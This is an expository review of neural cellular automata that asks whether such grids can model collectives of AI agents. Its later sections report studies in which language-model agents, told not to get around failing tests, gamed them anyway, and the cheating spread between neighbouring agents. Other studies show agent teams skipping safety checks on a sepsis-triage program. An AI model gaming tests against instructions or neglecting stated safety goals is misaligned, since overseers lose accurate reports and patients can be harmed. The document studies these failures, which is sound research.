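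Evolution might make coordinated changes, such as resizing a whole body, by acting on the regulatory handles that Hartl and colleagues described in 2026. Whether mutation and selection would find these handles has yet to be tested. It is also unclear what happens when cells within one population run different networks, which *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) identifies as a neglected case. In such a population, selection could also favor cells that spread at the expense of the whole, as in cancer.

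### Sharing stress

A competent cell in the wrong place may be unable to move because all its neighbors are already where they should be. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes a solution in which a cell's "stress", a signal of how far it is from its preferred state, leaks to its neighbors. The neighbors can't tell this stress from their own, so they become more willing to move.

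Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tested a version of this idea with black and white cells that should form a smiley face. A cell counts as stressed if its color is wrong for its position. Correctly placed cells signal where a cell of the other color is needed, and stressed cells move there by swapping places. Normally, stressed cells stop when they meet a correctly placed cell. With stress sharing, that cell opens a temporary tunnel to let them through.

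On a 30-by-30 grid, the population with stress sharing formed a perfect face after about 400 generations. After 1,000 generations, the hardwired population scored 0.975 and the competent cells without sharing scored 0.91. The scoring formula roughly doubles differences near the top of the scale. Competence without sharing gave an early lead but became a handicap after generation 400. The cells' corrections masked flaws in the genes, but the cells got stuck before they had corrected all of them.

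The benefit of sharing was less clear on a larger grid. At 50 by 50, no population finished within 1,000 generations, and the sharing population had fallen behind the hardwired one and was still catching up. Shreesha and Levin expect it to win eventually, but they lacked the computing power to run the experiment longer.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a shared signal, because stress sharing lets cells tunnel through correctly placed cells without displacing them. Tunneling would probably help blocked cells even without a stress signal, so the experiment needs a control with tunneling alone. The original hypothesis predicts that correctly placed cells will become restless and move aside, but in the experiment they never do. The program also calculates stress by comparing each cell with the target picture, which gives the cells information that an ordinary NCA lacks.

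### From a cell's energy to a body plan

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, let evolution determine whether cells use a stress signal. The cells have to form a French flag, and each cell's color depends on its level of a chemical that it exchanges with its neighbors. A cell dies if its energy reaches zero. It starts with 70 units and loses 0.8 per step, so it would die after about 88 steps without a supply. It receives energy according to how closely its stripe matches the target.

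After 250 generations, the tissue the researchers studied most closely had an average of 94.4 percent of its cells correct. Selection covered only the first 100 steps, but the tissue could repair some damage after that. When the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the tissue restored them within 10 steps, but it died by step 200 when they turned the whole stripe white. In runs of 1,000 steps, an average of 87.7 percent of cells were correct, though results varied widely.

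Stress was essential in this tissue. When the researchers held stress at zero, the match fell to 67.3 percent on average, and the cells of the red stripe died in the run they show. But they had chosen this tissue because it used stress as a signal. Of ten successful tissues that evolved separately, it was the only one that died without stress, and three did better without it. This tissue also did best when the target changed halfway through development, matching 89.2 percent of the new pattern compared with an average of 73 percent for the other nine. Because only one tissue depended on stress in this way, its advantage could come from some other feature of its network.

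Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that the cells' goal of staying alive scaled up into a goal of the whole tissue. But the model links the two goals from the start, because cells get energy for forming the flag. Each cell also receives the size of its group and the difference between that size and the size of a correct stripe. Cells still receive these inputs after damage, so unlike the cells of a lizard NCA, they have a running measure of error during repair. The experiment shows that evolution can find local rules that use such feedback. An experiment showing that a body-wide goal can arise from the cells' own needs would have to supply energy independently of the target pattern.

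The simulated tissue sometimes changed again long after it had settled, so the researchers looked for something similar in planarians. They used a drug to make cut worms regenerate without heads, then followed 181 of them until they died. More than four weeks after the cut, 22 percent began to change shape without any new injury, and 61 percent of those regained a normal body with one head. This supports the model only loosely, because the simulated tissue was correcting small errors in a nearly complete flag while the worms were replacing a missing head, and the model did not predict how many worms would change or when.

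## Reading the local rule and predicting the collective

Every cell in a standard NCA uses the same update rule, which has about 8,000 parameters. Researchers can inspect all of them, but they usually run a grid to find out what it will do. They learned by running grids, not by reading the parameters, that a damaged blue gecko can grow back green and that a few adversarial cells can change the label a grid gives a digit.

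### Why a known rule is hard to predict

A single update is easy to work out. The cell's 48 inputs go through 128 units, which produce 16 changes, using about 8,000 multiplications. Predicting many updates is harder. Each unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so a 64-by-64 grid can go through up to 42 million of these on/off outcomes in 80 steps. If someone knew all the outcomes in advance, along with which cells skip updates or die, the whole run would reduce to linear arithmetic. But each outcome depends on earlier ones, and finding them amounts to running the grid.

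The cells also depend on one another, so we cannot follow one cell while treating its surroundings as fixed. After 20 steps, a cell's state can depend on the starting states of 1,681 cells (a square 41 cells wide), all of which have been reacting to their own neighbors.

The same rule can also produce different results from different starting states. In one of the EngramNCA experiments by Guichard and colleagues, a single network learned to grow a blue square, a green circle or a red triangle, depending on a code in the seed cell. Predicting which shape this network will grow therefore requires knowing the seed as well as the rule.

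Individual parameters don't have a fixed meaning either. If two hidden channels are swapped and the weights are rearranged to match, the new rule draws exactly the same picture. Twelve hidden channels can be ordered in about 479 million ways. This is why Hartl and colleagues don't expect their size adjustments to work on a separately trained rule.

### What universality does and does not rule out

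Rule 110, which Spitznagel and Keuper use as their introductory example, is a simpler automaton than the Game of Life. It applies to a single row of on/off cells. An off cell turns on if its right neighbor is on, and an on cell turns off only if both its neighbors are on. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110, like the Game of Life, is universal, meaning that it can run any computer program from a suitable starting row.

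No method can always predict whether a given pattern will ever appear in a cellular automaton whose starting row can encode any program. With such a method, someone could choose a row that runs a program and a pattern that marks the program's end, and so find out whether the program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. The same limit applies to the Game of Life.

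We can answer questions about a fixed number of steps by running the automaton that far. But no general method can always predict a distant state much faster than running the automaton, because such a method would also speed up every program, and some programs provably can't run much faster than they do.

This argument concerns methods that work for every starting state, so many particular cases could still be predictable. Rule 90, from the same family of 256 rules as Rule 110, turns a cell on if exactly one of its two neighbors is on. After 1,024 steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start, so a single comparison gives its state without running the steps in between. Even a universal rule can be easy to predict from some starting states, such as the block in the Game of Life, which never changes.

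Trained rules may be easier to predict than universality implies, because training usually rewards convergence. A pool-trained flower rule turns seeds, half-grown flowers and older flowers into nearly the same picture, discarding much of the difference between them. A general-purpose computer has to preserve differences between its starting states, because they encode its program and data. The rule could still behave in complicated ways when started from states that training never reached.

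Questions about a finite grid's behavior are also decidable if its cells store numbers with limited precision. With 8 bits per number and no skipped updates, the standard grid has $256^{65{,}536}$ possible states, so it must eventually repeat one. In practice, that is too many states to check exhaustively.

Another obstacle, according to Mitchell, whose group evolved automata for the majority task, is a lack of useful abstractions. She told Quanta Magazine that programming languages provide them for ordinary computers, but nobody really knows how to come up with similar ones for massively distributed computation. The methods below are attempts to find a description of the collective that is shorter than the run itself.

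### Reading the rule as an equation

Physicists describe many local processes with partial differential equations, which relate how fast a quantity changes at each point to how it varies nearby. Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organising Textures*, derived an NCA from an equation of this kind:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = f(s,\ \nabla s,\ \nabla^2 s)$$

Here $s$ is the list of channel values at a point, $\nabla s$ is their slope, and $\nabla^2 s$ measures how much they differ from the values around that point. To solve the equation approximately, a computer divides space into cells and time into short steps. The Sobel filters estimate the slope, the Laplacian filter estimates the difference from the surroundings, and the trained network serves as $f$. The result is an NCA in which every cell updates at every step, so an NCA that randomly skips updates departs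 from the equation.

If this reading is right and the rule depends only on slopes and differences, it should work on any surface where these can be calculated. To test this prediction, the researchers replaced the filters with versions for hexagonal cells, which have six neighbors instead of eight. Rules trained only on square cells made the same textures after a brief realignment. The evidence is visual, but the test went well beyond the training conditions.

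The equation was much less help in explaining how the textures form. Turing could calculate which disturbances grow because his equations had only a few terms, but here $f$ is still the whole network, so the equation is no simpler than the network. Turing's approach would also require examining small disturbances around a given state, and for a finished lizard with 65,536 coordinates, the table of how each coordinate affects every other has about 4.3 billion entries. Kvalsund and Stovold mention several later attempts to interpret NCAs through equations and conclude that the derived equations are too complex for analytical techniques.

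Niklasson and colleagues described the "algorithms" their cells had learned by watching the grids. In a checkerboard texture, patches became black or white and then adjusted their size. In a bubble texture, when two bubbles came too close, one collapsed, which kept the density roughly constant. They compared this behavior with procedures a programmer might write, but did not extract a procedure from the weights.

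The researchers also colored the hidden channels to make them visible. In a coral-like texture, threads running along the two diagonals looked the same in the picture but had different hidden states, perhaps so that cells could keep track of a thread's direction. Each checkerboard square contained a gradient, which the researchers think gives cells a local coordinate system for setting the square's size. They call this kind of analysis "something of a dark art". Changing the gradient and measuring whether the squares change size would test the coordinate-system idea.

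Richardson and colleagues instead started from a known equation. They trained NCAs on simulated runs of the Gray-Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse, then tested them from new starting states. The learned rules generalized well, but predicting unseen behavior still required running them. The researchers also warn that different rules can produce similar behavior, so a good match doesn't prove that a rule shares the mechanism of the system it imitates. This matters for biology, where nobody knows the true equation. *Inferring rules of tissue organisation with neural cellular automata* (Schumacher, 2026) describes current work on interpretable ways to learn interactions between cells from tissue data.

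### Replacing the network with logic gates

A rule made of logic gates is easier to list than one made of thousands of decimal numbers. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained such rules for cells whose states consist only of 0s and 1s. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one, using one of 16 possible operations, such as AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1). The wiring stays fixed, and training determines which operation each gate performs.

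Backpropagation needs smooth changes, so during training the bits can take any value from 0 to 1, and formulas replace the operations. For example, AND becomes $a \cdot b$, and XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Each gate starts with a mixture of all 16 operations, and training gradually shifts it toward the useful ones. Afterward, each gate keeps only its most probable operation, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

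| Task | Bits per cell | Active gates |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 336 |
| Black-and-white checkerboard, 16×16 | 8 | 22 |
| Lizard outline, 20×20 | 128 | 577 |
| Grid of colored stripes, 14×14 | 64 | 465 |

The counts leave out gates that only pass on one of their inputs. For the checkerboard, Miotti and colleagues also removed gates with no connection to the output, which left five. They suggest that the size of the circuit matches the complexity of the pattern. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks used different numbers of bits and gates, and the researchers report this pruning only for the checkerboard. If three quarters of the checkerboard's active gates were unnecessary, many of the lizard's could be too.

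The researchers tested the Game of Life circuit on all 512 possible neighborhoods, and it was right every time. This proves that the circuit will follow Conway's rules on a grid of any size, but it doesn't make the collective any easier to predict. Someone with a complete and correct description of the circuit would still have to run the R pentomino for 1,103 steps to see it settle.

The five-gate checkerboard circuit should be easier to understand. Five gates can read at most ten different bits, so a person could list every possible case, at most 1,024 in total. One could also prove that a finished checkerboard stays unchanged when all cells update together by showing that one update changes no bits, including the hidden ones.

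The published findings about the checkerboard nevertheless came from running the circuit, not from predictions based on its five gates. The pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favors that direction. The circuit also worked on a grid four times as wide and four times as high, and it restored the pattern after a block of disabled cells came back into use. A circuit trained with every cell updating at once also worked when only 60 percent of cells updated at each step, which the researchers call unexpected.

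The method has so far worked only for small, simple patterns. Miotti and colleagues report numerical instability during training and say that harder tasks need extensive tuning. The lizard is only a 20-by-20 outline without color, but its circuit has 577 gates, too many to understand at a glance.

### Mapping where the grid ends up

Stovold and colleagues consider extracting equations from the parameters "highly non-trivial" and study the states of the grid instead. Each state of their color-changing gecko contains 61,200 numbers. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each state to two numbers. These two numbers are used as coordinates on a map, where the states of a run form a path.

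On these maps, the loop detected with persistent homology appears as a cycle between a green and a blue gecko. The map alone cannot show whether the gecko returns to the same state, because a path that rises like a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. Persistent homology avoids this problem by using the uncompressed data. It draws a ball around each point and grows the balls until they overlap. A real loop leaves a hole that stays open over a wide range of ball sizes, while accidental gaps soon close.

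A map of the gecko's states is more useful for prediction when it also shows where the grid will move next. To add this, the researchers picked points across the map, reconstructed a full grid from each, ran it for a few steps and plotted the direction in which it moved. Grids in the upper part moved toward green and those in the lower part toward blue. This helps explain why the damaged blue gecko came back green, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result. A stronger test would damage new geckos and predict each one's final color from its position on the map before running them. Some predictions may fail because two very different grids can share a position on a two-dimensional map.

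Mapping single cells gave a much messier picture, with many clusters. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, which described each cell using only five to eight of 1,088 available features. Averaging these features over all living cells recovered the cycle between green and blue. Stovold and colleagues consider this significant because the autoencoder was trained only on single cells. However, the data for each cell include the color channels, so a plain average of the original 17 channels might show the same cycle. Comparing the two averages would test whether the features add anything.

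The method was less informative for other models. For a woven texture with 12 channels, the sparse autoencoder found 12 features, which amounts to rediscovering the channels. For a model with 24 channels, it found only two features, both related to color. The results of persistent homology also depended on how much of the data the computer could process. It found nothing significant with 0.136 percent of the texture data, but found signs of a doughnut shape with 12.5 percent of the data from a smaller window.

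### Predicting the effect of a change

An intervention tests an explanation more directly, because the experimenter can state the expected result before making the change. The clearest example is the size adjustments by Hartl and colleagues. Training covered widths and heights from 25 to 49 pixels, but the formula for the strength of an adjustment also applies to other sizes. The researchers tested it from 15 to 57 pixels, with 16 runs for each size, against target pictures held out of training. They could predict the outcome from the formula without having to understand the individual weights.

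The researchers first identified the handles through correlations in their collection of adapted rules. The direction in which the rules' weights varied most correlated at −0.71 with the width of the picture, accounting for about half of the variation in width. Shifting a rule's weights along this direction stretched or compressed its pattern, which shows that the link is causal. The strength needed to split a picture in two with another handle varied between pictures, and the researchers found it by trial and error.

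The trained adjustments and the directions found in the collection both change width and height, but their similarity is only about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At least two quite different changes to the weights can therefore have the same effect, so these successes don't identify a single mechanism for size. Although a few directions are enough to control size, reproducing individual patterns accurately takes thousands.

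A designer can avoid some of this investigation by assigning meanings in advance, as Guichard and colleagues did with the codes for their three shapes. An observer who knows the code can predict which shape will grow. But knowing the code doesn't show how the cells build a triangle, and the prediction may not hold for combinations that were not included in training.

### Choosing what to inspect

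| What to inspect | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule of one cell | Limits that hold from every starting state, such as how fast a pattern can spread | Which states the cells will reach together |
| The state of the whole grid | Different modes or slow drift behind an unchanged picture | States that no recorded run has visited |
| Behavior | Whether the collective does its job in the tested conditions | Hidden differences and rare failures |

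Of these methods, only inspecting the rule can cover every starting state, but so far it has given guarantees only about simple properties or very small rules. Behavioral tests work for any rule, however complicated, but cover only the cases tried. The state of the whole grid helps connect the rule to the behavior it produces, because it can show why runs that look alike at first diverge later.

1. Work out what the design alone guarantees. With a three-by-three neighborhood, no signal can travel faster than one cell per step. As Richardson and colleagues explain, a rule without slope filters, using only the cell's own state, the local average and the Laplacian, treats all directions alike. If the task is small enough for a logic circuit, train one and check every case.
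2. Test behavior from many starting states and with many kinds of damage. This shows what needs explaining. Set some of the damaged grids aside without running them.
3. Record the full state during the tests and map it. Check any apparent loop in the uncompressed data, and use Lyapunov exponents to estimate how quickly small disturbances fade.
4. Where similar-looking runs diverge, compare the hidden channels and individual cells. Use the differences to form a specific hypothesis, such as that a certain gradient sets the size of the squares.
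5. Write down what should happen if the hypothesis is right, then change that gradient in several copies of the grid. Make random changes of the same size in other copies as a control. Blocking small updates during repair and copying hidden channels between digit models are useful interventions of this kind.
6. Predict the outcome for the damaged grids that were set aside, and then run them. Compare the score with that of the simplest guess. If 90 of 100 damaged geckos turn green, a map that gets 90 right has done no better than someone who always answers "green".

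## Judging whether these grids can stand in for collectives of AI agents

Few researchers have argued in print that NCAs could help align AI, which means making it reliably pursue what people intend. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025) make the argument briefly in the conclusion of *Neural cellular automata*, their review of NCAs in biology and AI. They expect AI built on the same principles to be more adaptable, resilient and collaborative. They also think it would be organized like a living thing, with capable parts inside capable wholes, so people could study it with the methods of neuroscience and psychology.

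This is an argument for building a new kind of AI, and it doesn't show that we can learn about today's agents from grids. It also counts resilience as a benefit for alignment, which holds only if the collective keeps the right goal. A resilient system can also restore the wrong result, as when a flatworm regrows two heads.

The conjecture about self-organizing agents in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* is closer to engineering, but it concerns tiny computers rather than AI models. Sakana AI goes further by placing its cellular bricks in the same line of research as its work on getting several leading AI models to reason together. But a shared research theme does not mean results from one system apply to the other. Most of the field is not working on this question, and Lemke and colleagues find that NCA research is moving toward medical imaging.

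### The practical case for a grid

The strongest case for using grids as a testbed is practical. Experimenters fully control every cell and know the goal exactly, because it is the loss. Runs also take very little compute. At about 10,000 multiplications per cell update, 100 steps of a 64-by-64 grid take about 4 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in well under a second.

Experiments on AI agents take far more computation than experiments on these grids. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a benchmark of 74 scenarios for teams of agents. Running all the scenarios once with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that can message one another takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and a large language model needs billions of operations for each token. The researchers note that most of their colleagues can't yet afford such experiments.

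Agents are also harder to measure. Researchers often have to use another language model to judge from transcripts or code whether an agent cheated or ignored a problem, and they usually can't inspect the internal states of the leading commercial models.

### What makes a testbed valid

These advantages matter only if the grid resembles the agents in the right way. Engineers test small model aircraft in wind tunnels because the same equations govern the air around the model and the full-size plane. But even a perfect replica can give the wrong drag if certain ratios don't match.

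A valid testbed therefore needs to share the mechanism under study with its target, not just the mechanism's name. In 2025, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao published a formal theory of "diffusion of responsibility", which concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion of responsibility in teams of language models and reached a similar practical conclusion, but they point out that the theory does not predict their findings. They instead measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

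The testbed should also yield predictions that hold in the target system, and researchers should write them down before testing them. These predictions should be better than a simpler model's. If an ordinary contagion model predicts how an error spreads among agents, an NCA that predicts the same thing adds little.

Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez call NCAs toy models even for biology, and note that nobody has worked out how a cell's numbers correspond to measurable properties of living cells. Nor has anyone established what in an AI agent would correspond to a hidden channel.

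### Cells and agents compared

| Property | Cells in a standard NCA | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One network in every cell | Often one model in every agent, but with different instructions, tools and conversations |
| Training | One loss for the whole grid | Alignment training mostly as a single assistant, before the team exists |
| Interests | None of their own | A user's request or an assigned role, which may conflict with others |
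| Planning | None, only a reaction to the current inputs | Can plan ahead, predict what others will do and try to persuade them |
| Messages | A few numbers, read at every update | Text, code and files, which may go unread |
| Instructions | None that a cell could disobey | Explicit rules that an agent can follow, break or explain away |
| Units trained separately | Generally can't interpret each other's hidden channels | Can read each other's text |

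The two systems are most alike in the first row. Agents that run the same model but have read different messages are somewhat like cells that share a rule but differ in state.

The difference in training may matter most. An NCA builder trains the cells to work as a whole and then tests whether the whole survives disturbance. Developers train a language model to behave well by itself, and other people then combine copies of it into a team. Many of the problems in agent teams arise when the copies are combined, a step that a standard NCA doesn't have.

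### Cheating that spreads between neighbors

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to the experiments with adversarial cells. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task that could not be completed. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

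Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Some networks were 16-by-16 lattices with wraparound edges, in which each agent had six neighbors, and the others had random links. Every agent saw the code its neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

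The adversarial digit cells would have suggested this outcome, since a few of them could spread a wrong label through cells that still ran the original rule. But a simple contagion model in which each agent has some chance of copying a neighbor would have suggested it too, so the result doesn't show that the grid was needed.

On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks contained cheating, although a planted agent was cheating there too. If the 2 percent figure includes these submissions, part of the gap between 44 and 2 percent comes from the choice of problem rather than the neighbors. Adversarial cells also had very different success with digits and lizards, so researchers could have learned from a grid that the spread of cheating depends on the task, but not which programming problem would be vulnerable.

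Other experiments by Vaid depend on the meaning of words, which has no counterpart in a grid. When a shared record labeled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. This fell to 68 percent when the record included one more line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence.

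The effect also varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, and looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe, which detects a chosen idea in a model's internal activity, measured how strongly the model represented permission to cheat. The average was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this only weakly supports the explanation, and the experiments that changed only the label are more convincing.

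Exposure also had a lasting effect. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the grids, some digits likewise kept their wrong label after the adversarial cells were gone. Someone familiar with the grids would have known to check for a lasting effect but could not have predicted its size.

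### Harm that no agent takes responsibility for

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the test data, which had 28 cases among 100 patients. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

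With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than single agents' programs did, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did find. The researchers estimated how much these behaviors mattered by adding them to a statistical model of the safety score. With the behaviors included, the advantage of single agents across all the AI models shrank by 84 percent, from 0.241 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

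That figure may be too high. The language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. The same behaviors accounted for much less of the gap in the news task.

No one could have predicted this failure from an NCA, because its cells have no assigned tasks and so no problem can fall outside a cell's responsibilities. The failure also differs from that of the simulated tripod, which regrew its shape but not its full movement. The researchers had selected the tripod's repair rule only for shape, whereas the team had a stated safety goal that its members often failed to check.

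The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. A standard NCA can't test that remedy, because no cell has a special role or oversees the whole grid. A builder could add a cell with wider perception and power over the others, but the collective would no longer be fully local.

### Separate agents for separate users

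Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user to serve and had the agents share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. In the computing task, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30 percent as a team whose agents could exchange messages, and 7 percent as a team whose agents could not.

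Larger teams also left more of the work undone. When team size rose from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The scenarios also changed with team size, so size may not be the only cause. This problem would not have shown up in a grid, because the builder sets how often cells update and cells don't become less active as the grid grows.

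In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81.0 percent) than with them (69.5 percent). A grid might have led to the opposite prediction, because cells that can't exchange signals can't coordinate. However, the agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, so they were not completely cut off from one another.

A grid would have been more useful for the personal assistant task. Groups placed a joint order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. In runs where the team placed an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94 to 99 percent of the time, but had it in its working context before committing only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

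NCA cells can fail in a similar way, for example when they settle on an answer to a puzzle before information from farther away arrives. In both systems, a unit commits before a signal can affect it, so making units wait should help. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1 percent of these runs, compared with 45.5 percent of reruns without the check. The comparison between cells and agents is limited because a cell can still change its answer later, while an agent can't easily undo an order.

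Grid-based reasoning also succeeds when identical units need to do different things. A grid whose cells start out alike needs random skipping or some other difference to break the symmetry. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar effect in groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Each group received either no number, one number shared by all nine agents, or a different number for each agent.

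| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The experimenters used the same numbers in the last two conditions and changed only how they distributed them. The total share of agents that chose option A stayed almost the same, but how evenly those choices were spread across the groups changed. A third model, Haiku, chose A in every condition, so a different input helps only if the agent responds to it.

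### Grids whose rules compete

Some newer grids add separate interests and continued learning. *Neuroevolution Arena* mentions Biomaker CA, in which different organisms run different learned programs. In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow put up to 15 separate networks on one grid, and each network kept training during the simulation to gain more territory.

If $A_i(x,y)$ is the degree to which network *i* occupies a cell, its loss is

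$$L_i = -\log\sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)$$

Doubling its total territory lowers a network's loss by about 0.69, whether it started with 10 cells or 10,000.

The networks compete for cells through the attack and defense channels that *Evolving Many Worlds* later adopted. A network's strength is the similarity of its attack to its opponent's defense plus the similarity of its attack to the defense of a fixed background. The softmax function converts these strengths into shares of the cell, and a network with less than 40 percent loses the cell. Ignoring the background's own share, strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 give shares of about 55 and 45 percent, so both networks can stay. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 give about 65 and 35 percent, so the weaker network loses the cell.

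Zhang and colleagues report that the territories of some pairs of networks grew and shrank together, which they interpret as early signs of cooperation. This is suggestive, but two networks could also grow together because both gain from a third's decline. Removing one partner and measuring whether the other loses territory would be a better test.

Competition does not reliably produce such behavior. According to *Evolving Many Worlds*, these grids often freeze, turn into noise or end with one network occupying every cell. *Evolving Many Worlds* addresses this by running many grids and keeping those that behave in new and varied ways. This method finds interesting cases but doesn't show how common they are.

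In *Digital Ecosystems*, Darlow describes a later version in which neighboring networks that had settled into separate territories began to share space in checkerboard patterns. Darlow also changed the training, so the loss now gives extra weight to the weakest network and rewards even populations. The program replants any network that dies out, and the networks share most of their layers. This version is a weaker model of conflicting interests than the original because it partly rewards the networks for keeping one another alive. Darlow also reports that the browser version is not exactly repeatable. After 94 steps, two runs from the same saved state differed over which network owned each cell in about 26 percent of cells, so even a grid needs repeated runs unless its software is exactly reproducible.

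Petri Dish NCA still lacks planning, language and a shared task. Adding a shared task would bring it closer to the teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied. For example, each network could be rewarded for its own territory while the whole grid also had to maintain a picture. Researchers could then vary the relative weight of the two goals and measure when the picture breaks down.

### A test that could fail in both systems

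*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* suggests that digit-classifying cells are easy to mislead because they must rely on signals from distant cells to detect a changed digit. If this applies to collectives in general, AI agents that are better at accepting their neighbors' reports of real changes should also be easier to mislead. The following experiment would test this on cells and agents using the same task.

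1. Draw digits on a lattice like Vaid's, where each unit has six neighbors. Each unit can tell which of the six positions around it belong to the digit. It exchanges messages only with its neighbors and gives a label after every round. Cells send numbers and agents send short texts.
2. Prepare a "fixed" version of each system, in which digits never change during training, and a "changing" version, in which they often do. For the agents, fine-tune copies of a small open model on the two kinds of run. Both versions must label undisturbed digits about equally well, or the comparison isn't fair.
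3. Change a 1 into a 7 during a run. Count how many units in the unchanged lower stroke switch to the label 7.
4. In separate runs, replace one unit in 50 with a corrupted one that tries to make the others answer 8. Train the corrupted cell against a frozen copy of the grid. For the corrupted agent, try many messages on copies of the other agents and keep those that work best. Count how many ordinary units switch to 8.
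5. Measure how often a single agent changes its label when one, two or more neighbors disagree with it. Use these rates in a simple contagion model to predict the result of step 4.

The changing version is expected to follow more real changes than the fixed version, but the corrupted unit is also expected to mislead a larger share of its ordinary units, by at least 10 percentage points. Researchers should register this threshold before the test and repeat the training several times.

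The prediction would be wrong for cells if those trained on fixed digits were just as easy to mislead. Thin strokes, or small differences between a cell's outputs, would then be more likely explanations for the original result. The prediction could also hold for cells but fail for agents, because an agent in the lower stroke can ask exactly which positions are filled at the top and check whether the answers are consistent. If this lets agents respond to real changes without becoming easier to mislead, the trade-off found in cells is a poor guide to agents.

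If the prediction holds in both systems, that would justify using grids to screen ideas about this trade-off before testing them on agents, which costs much more. The researchers would still need to repeat the agent experiment on real work such as programming. They should also compare the grid's prediction with that of the contagion model from step 5. If the contagion model does just as well, they can use it instead of the grid because it is simpler.
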